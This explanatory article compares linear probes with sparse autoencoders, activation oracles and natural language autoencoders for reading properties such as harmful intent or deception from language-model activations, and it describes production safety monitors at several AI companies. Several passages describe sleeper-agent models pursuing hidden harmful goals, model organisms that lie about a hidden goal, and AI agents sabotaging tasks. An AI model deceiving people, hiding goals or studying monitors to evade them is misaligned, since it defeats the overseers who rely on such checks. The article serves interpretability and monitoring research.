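# Do natural-language interpretability tools outperform linear probes?

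## Linear probes, and the tools meant to improve on them

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, this internal state may carry information that never reaches the written output, such as that a request is harmful or a statement is false. A tool that reads the internal state could detect that information. The simplest such tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that looks for one property at a time. Newer tools have far more capacity, and some describe the internal state in plain English. Whether they detect anything better than a linear probe does is disputed, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as detection.

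### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the earlier layers have added.

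An activation is the list of numbers in the residual stream for one token after one layer. Researchers also use the word for other internal quantities, but nearly all the work on this question uses the residual stream. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses activations of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers produces 80,000 activations.

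Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, moves it only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token can hold information about everything before it. The activation's individual entries have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a single entry, such as number 1,207, to represent "this request is harmful". If the model represents this in a simple way, it does so as a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of all the entries.

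### How a linear probe works

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. A probe has its own trainable parameters, but training it doesn't change the network.

For a yes-or-no property, the probe takes an activation h and computes

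p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a fixed offset. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the property is present. The probe responds only to changes along the direction w. As Tsatsos notes, an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

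To find w and b, a researcher collects texts with known labels, y = 1 where the property is present and y = 0 where it is absent, runs the model on each and stores the activations. A fitting program then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the examples:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss is close to zero when the probe gives a positive example a p near 1, and it grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting the probe is a convex problem. The fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, so two people with the same data and settings should end up with practically the same probe.

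As an example of the scale, Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on prompts from XSTest, a public set of 450 that matches dangerous requests with innocent ones containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and standardised every entry so that none dominated merely because its values were large. The last step was logistic regression, the usual name for the formula and loss above.

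*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) warns that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 training examples will fit those examples perfectly whether or not the activations contain any signal. The study therefore scored its probe only on examples outside the training data and penalised large weights. It also reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure how well the probe would score by chance.

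The researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring on the rest.

A text has one activation per token, but its label usually applies to the whole text, so a probe needs a way to pool many scores into one. Mean pooling averages over the tokens, last-token pooling uses only the final one, and max pooling keeps the highest score. With a linear score, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards, but the order matters when taking a maximum. Which method works best depends on where the evidence is in the text. A single dangerous sentence in a long document barely changes the mean but can determine the maximum, and so can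 a harmless token with an unusually high score. The research group EleutherAI found mean pooling generally more accurate than last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and less accurate on another. It is also risky to train a probe with one pooling method and use it with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a direction fitted on last tokens did worse in every comparison when it was applied to all tokens with max pooling.

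The output is still a number between 0 and 1. To act on it, someone has to set a threshold τ and flag every text that scores above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of probes that catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose τ on validation data, which are labelled texts kept apart from both the training texts and the final test. Tuning τ on the test set would have made the probe look better than it was. They picked the τ that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic.

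A linear probe can fail even when the activation contains the information, because it measures only what a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw image data. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time. A model may store a property nonlinearly or spread it over several tokens, and stronger tools might recover what a linear probe misses.

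### The newer tools

Expressive probes, the closest relatives of linear probes, also learn to answer one fixed question from labelled examples, but they can compute more than a weighted sum. Some pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. An attention probe learns how much each token should count. One weight vector rates the tokens, and a softmax function turns the ratings into shares that add up to one. A second weight vector scores each token, and the probe averages the scores using those shares. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) writes this as softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀAθ_v, where A holds the activations, one row per token, and θ_q and θ_v are the two weight vectors. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues uses the highest-scoring token instead of the softmax average, so that the rest of a long document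 does not dilute the score of a short attack. The largest expressive probes are small transformers that take in activations from many layers and tokens at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that single features will match concepts a person would recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. A person or a language model labels a feature afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. To detect a chosen concept, researchers train an SAE probe, which is a linear classifier on SAE features instead of raw activations. If the dictionary contains the right concept, the probe should have less to learn from labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries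 of roughly 16,000 to one million features, picked the 16 or 128 whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression on those.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and produces text about them. One kind, the activation oracle (AO), answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt containing a few placeholder tokens and an ordinary question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and add the activations to the oracle's residual stream at the placeholders. The other kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a model that writes the description with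 another that must rebuild the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that NLAs, unlike SAEs, use ordinary English instead of a learned dictionary, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

### Capacity, and when the question is settled

These tools differ in how much they can compute from an activation, and in whether someone has to fix the question before training starts.

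| Tool | What training produces | When the question is settled | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weight per entry and an offset | Before training, by the labels | One score |
| Expressive probe | Anything from two weight vectors to a small transformer | Before training, by the labels | One score |
| SAE | A dictionary of thousands of features or more | Afterwards, when someone interprets the features | A list of active features |
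| SAE probe | Weights on selected SAE features | Before the probe's training, by the labels | One score |
| Activation oracle | A fine-tuned language model | At the moment of use | Text |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models | No question | Text |

How expressive a tool is and whether it answers in natural language are separate properties. A transformer probe over many layers has a good deal of capacity but returns a single number. The logit lens, an older technique that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention, needs no extra training and returns a ranking of words, which it gets by multiplying an activation by the matrix that the model uses to predict its next token. When a verbalizer beats a linear probe, the cause could therefore be the verbalizer's size, in which case a bigger probe might do just as well.

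### How to measure detection

A detection task tests whether a detector can separate texts that have a named property (positives) from texts that don't (negatives), using texts with known labels. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the FPR. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare, because if one conversation in a hundred involves deception, a detector that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate.

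Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built nine tasks about the written reasoning of language models, measure performance with g-mean², the true positive rate times the true negative rate. A detector that gives the same answer every time scores 0, because one of the two rates is zero. Random guessing by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score depends on the threshold, so for each probe they tried 99 evenly spaced thresholds on validation data and fixed the best one before testing.

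AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from high to low. Kantamneni and colleagues define AUROC in an equivalent but more useful way, as the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

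Suppose a probe gives three positive texts the scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, and three negative texts 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing, so it gets only the three negatives right. Other thresholds give different results, and at 0.25 it gets five of the six texts right.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.375 | 2/3 | 0 | 83% | 0.67 |
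| 0.25 | 1 | 1/3 | 83% | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. There are nine pairs here. The positives at 0.45 and 0.40 score above all three negatives, and the positive at 0.30 scores above two but below the negative at 0.35. The positive therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. The ranking is nearly right and only the threshold is bad, but accuracy alone would make this probe look no better than chance.

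Such gaps can decide a comparison between a probe and a language model. A model that answers only yes or no produces no score, so it gives only one point on the ROC curve and an AUROC can't be computed. Ivanova and colleagues left their yes-or-no language-model monitors out of the AUROC comparison for this reason. A researcher can often get a score from a verbalizer by reading the probability it assigns to "yes".

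AUROC counts performance at lax thresholds as well as strict ones, but a monitor on heavy traffic can use only strict ones, because lax ones would raise too many false alarms. Even at an FPR of 1 percent, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also report the TPR at an FPR of 1 percent.

All these figures also depend on where the test texts come from. Test data are in distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution (OOD) when they differ in kind. Kantamneni and colleagues created OOD tests by changing the language of some prompts and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters in others. The conference abstract of the Ivanova testbed, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, gives more weight to OOD scores because in-distribution scores often reflect shortcuts specific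 to one dataset. One task in the testbed is to predict whether a model is about to stop reasoning. Longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so without controls a detector could score well by measuring length.

### Two questions under one title

One way to test whether the newer tools outperform linear probes is to take a property that somebody has already named, such as deception, and compare how well each tool separates the positives from the negatives on the same test texts. This is a detection task in the sense just defined, and AUROC or g-mean² can settle which tool does better.

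The question can also be which tool finds a property that nobody has named. An auditor who receives a new model may not know that it hides a goal, or that a fault in its training data has given it an odd habit. Unless the auditor knows what property to look for, they can't label examples of it to fit a probe. A tool succeeds here if it reveals the problem at all. Researchers can test this with a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a hidden trait that the researchers know and the tool's user does not. A tool may do well on one of these questions and badly on the other, so better performance on named properties is weak evidence of better performance on unnamed ones.

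## The case for simple probes

When the property to detect is already known, a linear probe is the easiest tool to try, and several interpretability researchers doubt that the newer tools add much to it. Most of the case rests on three works from 2025. The first is the SAE study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The second, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), compared a dozen methods of detecting 500 concepts and also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a concept. The third is a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explaining why Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving SAE research a lower priority. The team had good reason to want SAEs to succeed, because it had trained and released the ones that both other studies used on Google's Gemma models.

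### Linear readability and labels

A detector with more capacity than a linear probe helps only if a weighted sum of the activations misses relevant information. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Wu and colleagues call an important assumption in much of the field, a model encodes concepts as directions, or small groups of directions, in its activations. If it encodes harmful intent as such a direction, a linear probe already recovers nearly all of that information, and a larger detector's extra capacity mainly adds ways to overfit.

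Some results support the case for simple probes. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then pursue a harmful hidden goal. The researchers trained a probe on generic pairs that contained nothing about the trigger or the goal, such as a question about whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probe predicted when the model would start pursuing the harmful goal, with an AUROC above 0.99. But these models were artificial, and a goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to detect. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) studied a less contrived task, predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer will be unsafe. A linear probe on the activations did significantly better than humans,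 strong language models and text classifiers.

Extra capacity adds little for many properties, but there is evidence that it sometimes matters. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained lie detectors on 163,016 transcripts and found that both more data and more capacity improved the detection of sabotage by AI agents. They cite earlier work suggesting that models represent different kinds of deception differently, or along many directions at once. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compared linear probes with partly retrained copies of the model, and the best method added about one layer's worth of computation.

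The second argument is that labels specify the property a probe should detect, whereas an SAE has to have learned a matching feature without them, and a verbalizer's output has to mention the property. One commenter on the DeepMind post imagined an SAE that learns "schmarmful intent", a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. That feature might accurately reflect the model's internal concept and still be the wrong detector for the benchmark's definition.

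A probe's ability to combine concepts matters most when a policy defines what counts as harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy behind a probe at the AI company Reflection AI. The policy treats developing a patch as always harmless, deploying a worm as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. There is no particular reason to expect a model to have a single built-in concept with those boundaries, but a probe can combine related concepts that the model does have. Smith and colleagues suggest that their own harmful-intent probe may have done this.

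Labels can also be cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples per concept and had a language model write examples for less than $0.00006 each, which comes to under one cent per concept.

### Scores and fair baselines

The owner of a probe can choose how to trade one kind of error against another. For their cyberattack probe, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false positives in innocent cybersecurity questions. One extra percentage point of false positives in ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. A verbalizer produces a paragraph, which someone must convert into a score before they can adjust this trade-off.

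A probe's threshold is only as reliable as the data used to choose it. Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds at which their probe flagged at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions. At those thresholds, it flagged 0.56 percent of sessions in a collection of ordinary coding work and 5.73 percent of a set of harmless security requests. But an operator can count these errors and adjust the threshold.

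Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. They have mostly relied on substitutes, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs advance understanding, they should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. Smith and colleagues add that people should be able to describe the task without mentioning interpretability, and that the comparison should be with well-implemented baselines. On this view, a method has not been shown to be useful if it has beaten only a badly tuned probe or has not been compared with a probe at all.

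A fair test also has to guard against luck. Suppose a researcher trains 30 versions of a new detector and reports whichever scores highest on the test set. One of them will probably beat the baseline even if the method has no advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this with what they call a quiver of arrows. They start with five ordinary classification methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and try ten settings of each. Validation data pick the winner, and the test set gives its score. Then they add the new method to the quiver and repeat the procedure. The new method's value is

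test AUROC of the winner with it − test AUROC of the winner without it.

The difference can be negative, because a method may do best on validation data by chance and then do worse on test data. This standard is demanding, but it suits someone who already has the ordinary methods and is deciding whether to add another.

Marks, an Anthropic researcher who later worked on natural language autoencoders, objected to what the DeepMind team inferred from such tests. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, so a failure at probing is weak evidence about the quality of the split. He also argued that a probe used purely as a classifier isn't really interpretability, and that its better results should lower people's opinion of the whole field, not just of SAEs. A member of the team replied that if the justification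 for SAEs is practical, they ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

The two positions are compatible because a failed comparison counts against a method only on the task tested. Steering is a different task, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to the AxBench results, argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines at it.

### What a reading costs

For a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 entries, a linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per entry, or about 2 × 4,096 ≈ 8,000 operations per token. The model already computes the activations during normal operation.

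For a language model, a standard approximation puts the cost of processing one token at two operations per parameter, so a verbalizer with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. If it writes 150 tokens about one activation, the total is

150 × 2 × 8 billion = 2.4 trillion operations,

or some 300 million times the cost of the probe. The ratio depends on how people use the verbalizer. If it describes only one activation from a 1,000-token conversation, while the probe scores all 1,000, the ratio falls to about 300,000. If it reads a 20-token question and answers with a single word, it needs about 320 billion operations, still 40 million times the cost of scoring one token.

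Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for a text classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model uses 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

Besides the extra arithmetic, a probe can slow a live server and takes engineering work to deploy. Alfano and colleagues measured a recurrent probe of about 350,000 parameters on a live server with 64 simultaneous users, holding back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, output fell by 4.8 percent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a dedicated processor for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6 percent. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that serving software mixes tokens from many users' requests in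 one pass, so a team has to work out which activations belong to which user. The probe's advantage in resource use is decisive for a monitor that reads all traffic but nearly irrelevant to an auditor examining twenty activations.

### Probes in production

Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers. A moving average smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, which keeps the calculation linear. Training gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can learn from a label on a whole conversation without treating the conversation's harmless opening as harmful.

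When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned language model reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. In a trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The full system used about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model read every exchange. On recorded attacks, the probe alone nearly matched the language-model classifier, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

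Kramár and colleagues at Google, whose findings informed the probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, selected a more complex design than a linear probe. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages within short windows and keeps the highest average. Its weighted test error was 2.64 percent, against 6.18 percent for a mean-pooled linear probe, which did especially badly on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, had an error of 2.04 percent but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Using the probe and sending only the roughly 8 percent of cases where it was uncertain to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

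OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes activation classifiers for sensitive domains on two of its models, Sol and Terra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also uses such classifiers to monitor its models internally. Alfano and colleagues compare the published designs.

| Developer | Calculation at each token | How the probe combines tokens | Linear? |
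|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Attention in windows, then the maximum | No |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention with decay | No |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent network | No |

Only one of the four is strictly linear, and it works alongside a language model. Production use is good evidence for small detectors trained on labelled data for one fixed question, but weaker evidence that those detectors should be linear. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, a recurrent probe and a simpler token-by-token network performed about equally with 10,000 labelled passages, and the recurrent probe gained more from additional data.

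### Objections and replies

A probe finds only what somebody trained it to find. Wu and colleagues concede that supervised methods in general require the concept to be specified in advance. Goldowsky-Dill, a safety researcher, replies that every kind of monitoring gets much harder when nobody knows what to look for. A language model reading transcripts also detects bad behavior better when its prompt includes examples. This reduces the probe's disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it, because a language model can at least attempt a new question immediately. Alfano and colleagues want to develop probes that users can redirect with a prompt instead of retraining.

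The need for labels is less of an obstacle now that language models can produce them. An automated judge labelled all of the more than one million passages in Reflection AI's training set. But Marks describes a harder case, in which no available data separate the thought of interest from similar ones. A model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its human evaluator believes will give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right. If evaluators can't identify their own mistakes, they can't label the cases where the two models differ. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. That disagreement is unresolved, and it matters most for models that know more than their evaluators.

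Even with plenty of labels, a probe may learn something that only correlates with the label. Smith and colleagues found that the harmless prompts in their training data included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They noticed because an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes, and they doubt they would have caught the problem with linear probes alone. Defenders of probes reply that simpler checks can find such faults. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages with the highest scores.

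*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes postpone the work of understanding a model until people must validate the detector. One good way to validate a probe is to hold the text constant. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one is lying. Their largest probe, a small transformer, told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which it could not have done from the wording.

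A probe can also detect information that is present but unused by the model. The AxBench results illustrate this gap between detection and use. Wu and colleagues compared the linear probe with difference-in-means, which subtracts the average negative activation μ₀ from the average positive one μ₁. The two detected concepts equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 for the probe and 0.942 for difference-in-means, but as steering directions they scored 0.098 and 0.239, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 2.

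Some algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose both classes have bell-shaped distributions with averages μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries vary together. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The factor Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from noisy directions, which helps it classify, but the model's later layers may hardly respond to the resulting direction. Weak steering therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept, because a probe can detect a concept well without identifying the mechanism that uses it.

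Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, examined a related concern using monitors much larger than linear probes. The task was to detect whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the run that produced the answer, and others used activations from a rerun of the same text in a different chat format. Across four models, the first group reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 and the second 0.95 to 0.97, so most of the signal was available without access to the original computation.

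Defenders of probes can accept all this and reply that a monitor only has to predict misbehavior, so a reliable correlate is enough. That reply is weaker when conditions change, because a correlate, unlike a cause, can stop predicting the behavior. Oldfield and colleagues found a hint of this in their data, where access to the original computation helped notably more on examples in which rewording the prompt changed what the model did.

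## The case for tools that answer in natural language

Researchers build verbalizers so that they can do the expensive training once and then ask any question about any activation in plain English. Whether that is realistic depends on what the tools learn during training, which in turn depends on how they are built.

### From Patchscopes to LatentQA

In early 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, a method that requires no additional training. It takes an activation from one prompt, inserts it while a model is processing another prompt, and lets the model continue the text. Later that year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt defined LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and fine-tuned a model to do it. Their data came from synthetic conversations in which an assistant had a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) to behave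 in a particular way, such as talking like a pirate. These instructions supplied the correct answers. The next few projects trained models for narrow tasks, such as describing how another model represented its user or explaining SAE features. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model more varied training to see whether it could answer questions unlike any in its training data, and called the result an activation oracle.

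### How an activation oracle works

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, which is the model under study. A researcher runs the target model on some text and stores the activations of one or more tokens from one layer. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder for each activation (in practice, a question mark) and a question. After the oracle's second layer has processed this prompt, the software changes the residual stream at each placeholder from h to

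h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Here v is the stored activation and ‖h‖ is the length of h (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The remaining layers run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer one token at a time.

The formula gives the added vector the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the software adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of v. This lets the oracle accept inputs of very different sizes without any adjustment, including the difference between the activations of two models. However, only the direction of v affects the oracle, while a linear probe on raw activations can also use their length.

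Pan and colleagues had replaced h completely. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the activations at the placeholders grew far too large during training, increasing 20-fold when h was replaced after the first layer and 100,000-fold after the second. Adding a vector of matched length, rather than replacing h, solved the problem.

The training set has about one million examples of three kinds.

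| Kind of data | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instructions in the system prompt |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" | Labels from seven public datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before, or just after? | The text itself |

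The system-prompt questions come from Pan and colleagues' data. The classification questions cover sentiment, verb tense, the truth of simple statements and similar properties. For context prediction, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of a web page or chat and has to produce the tokens next to that stretch. This task needs no labels, so its data are limited only by the supply of text.

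Two choices in the classification data make shortcuts harder. Two-thirds of the examples supply the activation of a single token, because an oracle given activations for a whole passage can often solve the task by text inversion. That token's position varies between one and five tokens from the end of the text. The oracle generalised poorly when the position was fixed.

Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's original weights, which stay fixed. With the adapter switched off, the oracle is the target model again, so a single copy can both produce the activations and be trained to interpret them. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 90 GPU-hours on H200s for Llama-3.3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to fine-tuned versions of the target models without further training. This helps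 when an auditor's suspect model is a modified copy of a public one.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA doesn't answer questions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic instead based the feedback on how well the second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation from the description. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens. At about the same time as the Anthropic work, Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles.

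The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector, and the activation, scaled by a constant, takes the place of one token's initial numbers. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model up to the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and offset turn its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. For an activation h, a description z and a reconstruction AR(z), training tries to minimise the average of

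‖h − AR(z)‖²,

after scaling every activation to length 1. Like the oracle, then, the NLA ignores how long an activation was.

The verbalizer and reconstructor begin as copies of the target model. Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because the target model was not trained on such inputs. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to briefly analyze which features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce this analysis from the last token's activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the analysis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "leads the witness", since Claude is guessing at another model's processing from the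 text alone, and that it gives the descriptions unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and each earns the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²,

so a description scores better the closer the reconstruction comes. Training makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions. In practice, the researchers applied a logarithm to the reward and added a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting behavior, which helps to keep the text readable.

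They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

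That is an impressive amount to recover from a few paragraphs of English, but it doesn't show that the description mentions what an auditor cares about. Suppose the direction for harmful intent accounts for 0.1 percent of the variance. Leaving harmful intent out of the description then lowers FVE by at most 0.001, so training only weakly favors descriptions that include it. A linear probe doesn't have this bias towards large effects, because it is trained on labels to find the direction that separates the two classes, however little of the variance that direction accounts for.

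NLAs also take much more compute to train than oracles. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B, a model a third of the size, took 12 GPU-hours.

### Predictive concept decoders

One objection to both tools is that nobody can see which part of an activation led to which words. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by putting a short list of concepts between the activation and the answer. An encoder scores each token's activation against 32,768 learned directions and keeps only the 16 highest scores. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives those 16 and a question, but never the activation itself. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions. The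 researchers first train the two together on web text, where the decoder has to predict the next 16 tokens from the encoded concepts of the previous 16. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user. An auditor who doubts an answer can look up the concepts behind it, but the list can leave out information the decoder needs. On one type of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful instructions, removing the concept bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder recognised the harmful request.

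### Any question, and questions nobody asked

The main argument for verbalizers is their generality. Someone who wants to check twenty properties needs twenty labelled datasets if they use linear probes, but only has to write twenty questions if they use an activation oracle. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on seven classification datasets absent from its training, and it did better than an untrained model. They also gave an oracle the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its original, a kind of input it had never seen. They used one fixed prompt for this, whereas the established method for reading such differences took about 100 trial runs to tune.

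Oracles save fewer labels than they seem to, though, because someone still has to collect examples with known answers to measure how often the oracle is right about a new property, and those examples could also train a probe. Investigators also need to check how they word their questions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. Labels cost as little as a cent per concept in the AxBench study, so saving money is a weak reason to prefer an oracle. Speed is a better reason, because an investigator who becomes suspicious halfway through a transcript can question the oracle immediately and then ask a follow-up.

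An NLA can also point researchers to possibilities that no one had thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they usually start their frontier audits with only vague ideas about why a model did something, and that these are hard to turn into precise questions. In one audit, the NLA's descriptions led them to faulty training data that they might not have known to look for.

They also argue that an unprompted statement is stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 21 chance (odds of 1 to 20) that the model represents its user as a Russian speaker. An oracle asked directly answers "yes" 90 percent of the time when this is true and, because the question suggests the answer, 30 percent of the time when it is false. An NLA mentions Russian 40 percent of the time when it is true and 1 percent when it is false. The odds after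 a "yes" or a mention are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of that tool's first rate to its second.

| Result | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers "yes" | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 13% |
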